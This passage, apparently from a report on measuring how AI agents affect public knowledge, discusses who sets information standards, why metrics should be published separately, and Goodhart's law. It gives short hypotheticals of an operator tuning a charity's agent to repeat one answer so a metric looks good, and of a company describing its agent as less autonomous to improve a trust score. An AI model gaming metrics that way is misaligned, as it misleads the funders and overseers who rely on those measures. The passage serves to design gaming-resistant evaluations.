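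The disagreement about who defines the quality of information is the hardest to resolve. Marchal and colleagues point out that societies don't have a single set of goals for knowledge, and that standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing questions that have a clear answer. For example, they can check answers about how long the drops keep against the manufacturer's leaflet. For elections, Lai and colleagues suggest asking people who had planned to vote which information they consulted and whether it led them to the correct polling place. Researchers could measure this without deciding whose politics were right.

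Contested subjects have no agreed reference, such as a leaflet, to measure against. A single score for "information quality" would hide a decision about how much to value accuracy, variety or the inclusion of minority views. Publishing each measure separately would be better, because readers could then judge for themselves how much each one matters. Marchal and colleagues propose that people might at least agree on procedures, such as keeping knowledge systems transparent, open to revision and outside any one group's control. Such agreement wouldn't settle whether a particular change in people's opinions was an improvement.

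A published indicator can also become a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If funders judged the charity by how many patients knew the right storage time, the charity could make its agent repeat "four weeks" in every answer and neglect everything else. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes "trust impact scores" based on features such as an agent's autonomy, memory and tools. These scores might help predict which agents need watching, but they don't measure how an agent affected anyone's trust. A company could also improve its score by describing its agent as less autonomous.

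Changing the questions makes this kind of gaming less rewarding. Suppose an observatory has a bank of 400 facts about glaucoma and draws 20 at random for each survey. An operator that coached patients on 40 of them would, on average, affect only two questions. The observatory could publish the 20 questions after each round so that others could check them. It could also repeat a few each year to track changes. Operators would soon learn the repeated questions, so the observatory should compare results on those with results on new ones. If patients improved only on the repeated questions, they would probably have learned the answers to those questions and little else about glaucoma.
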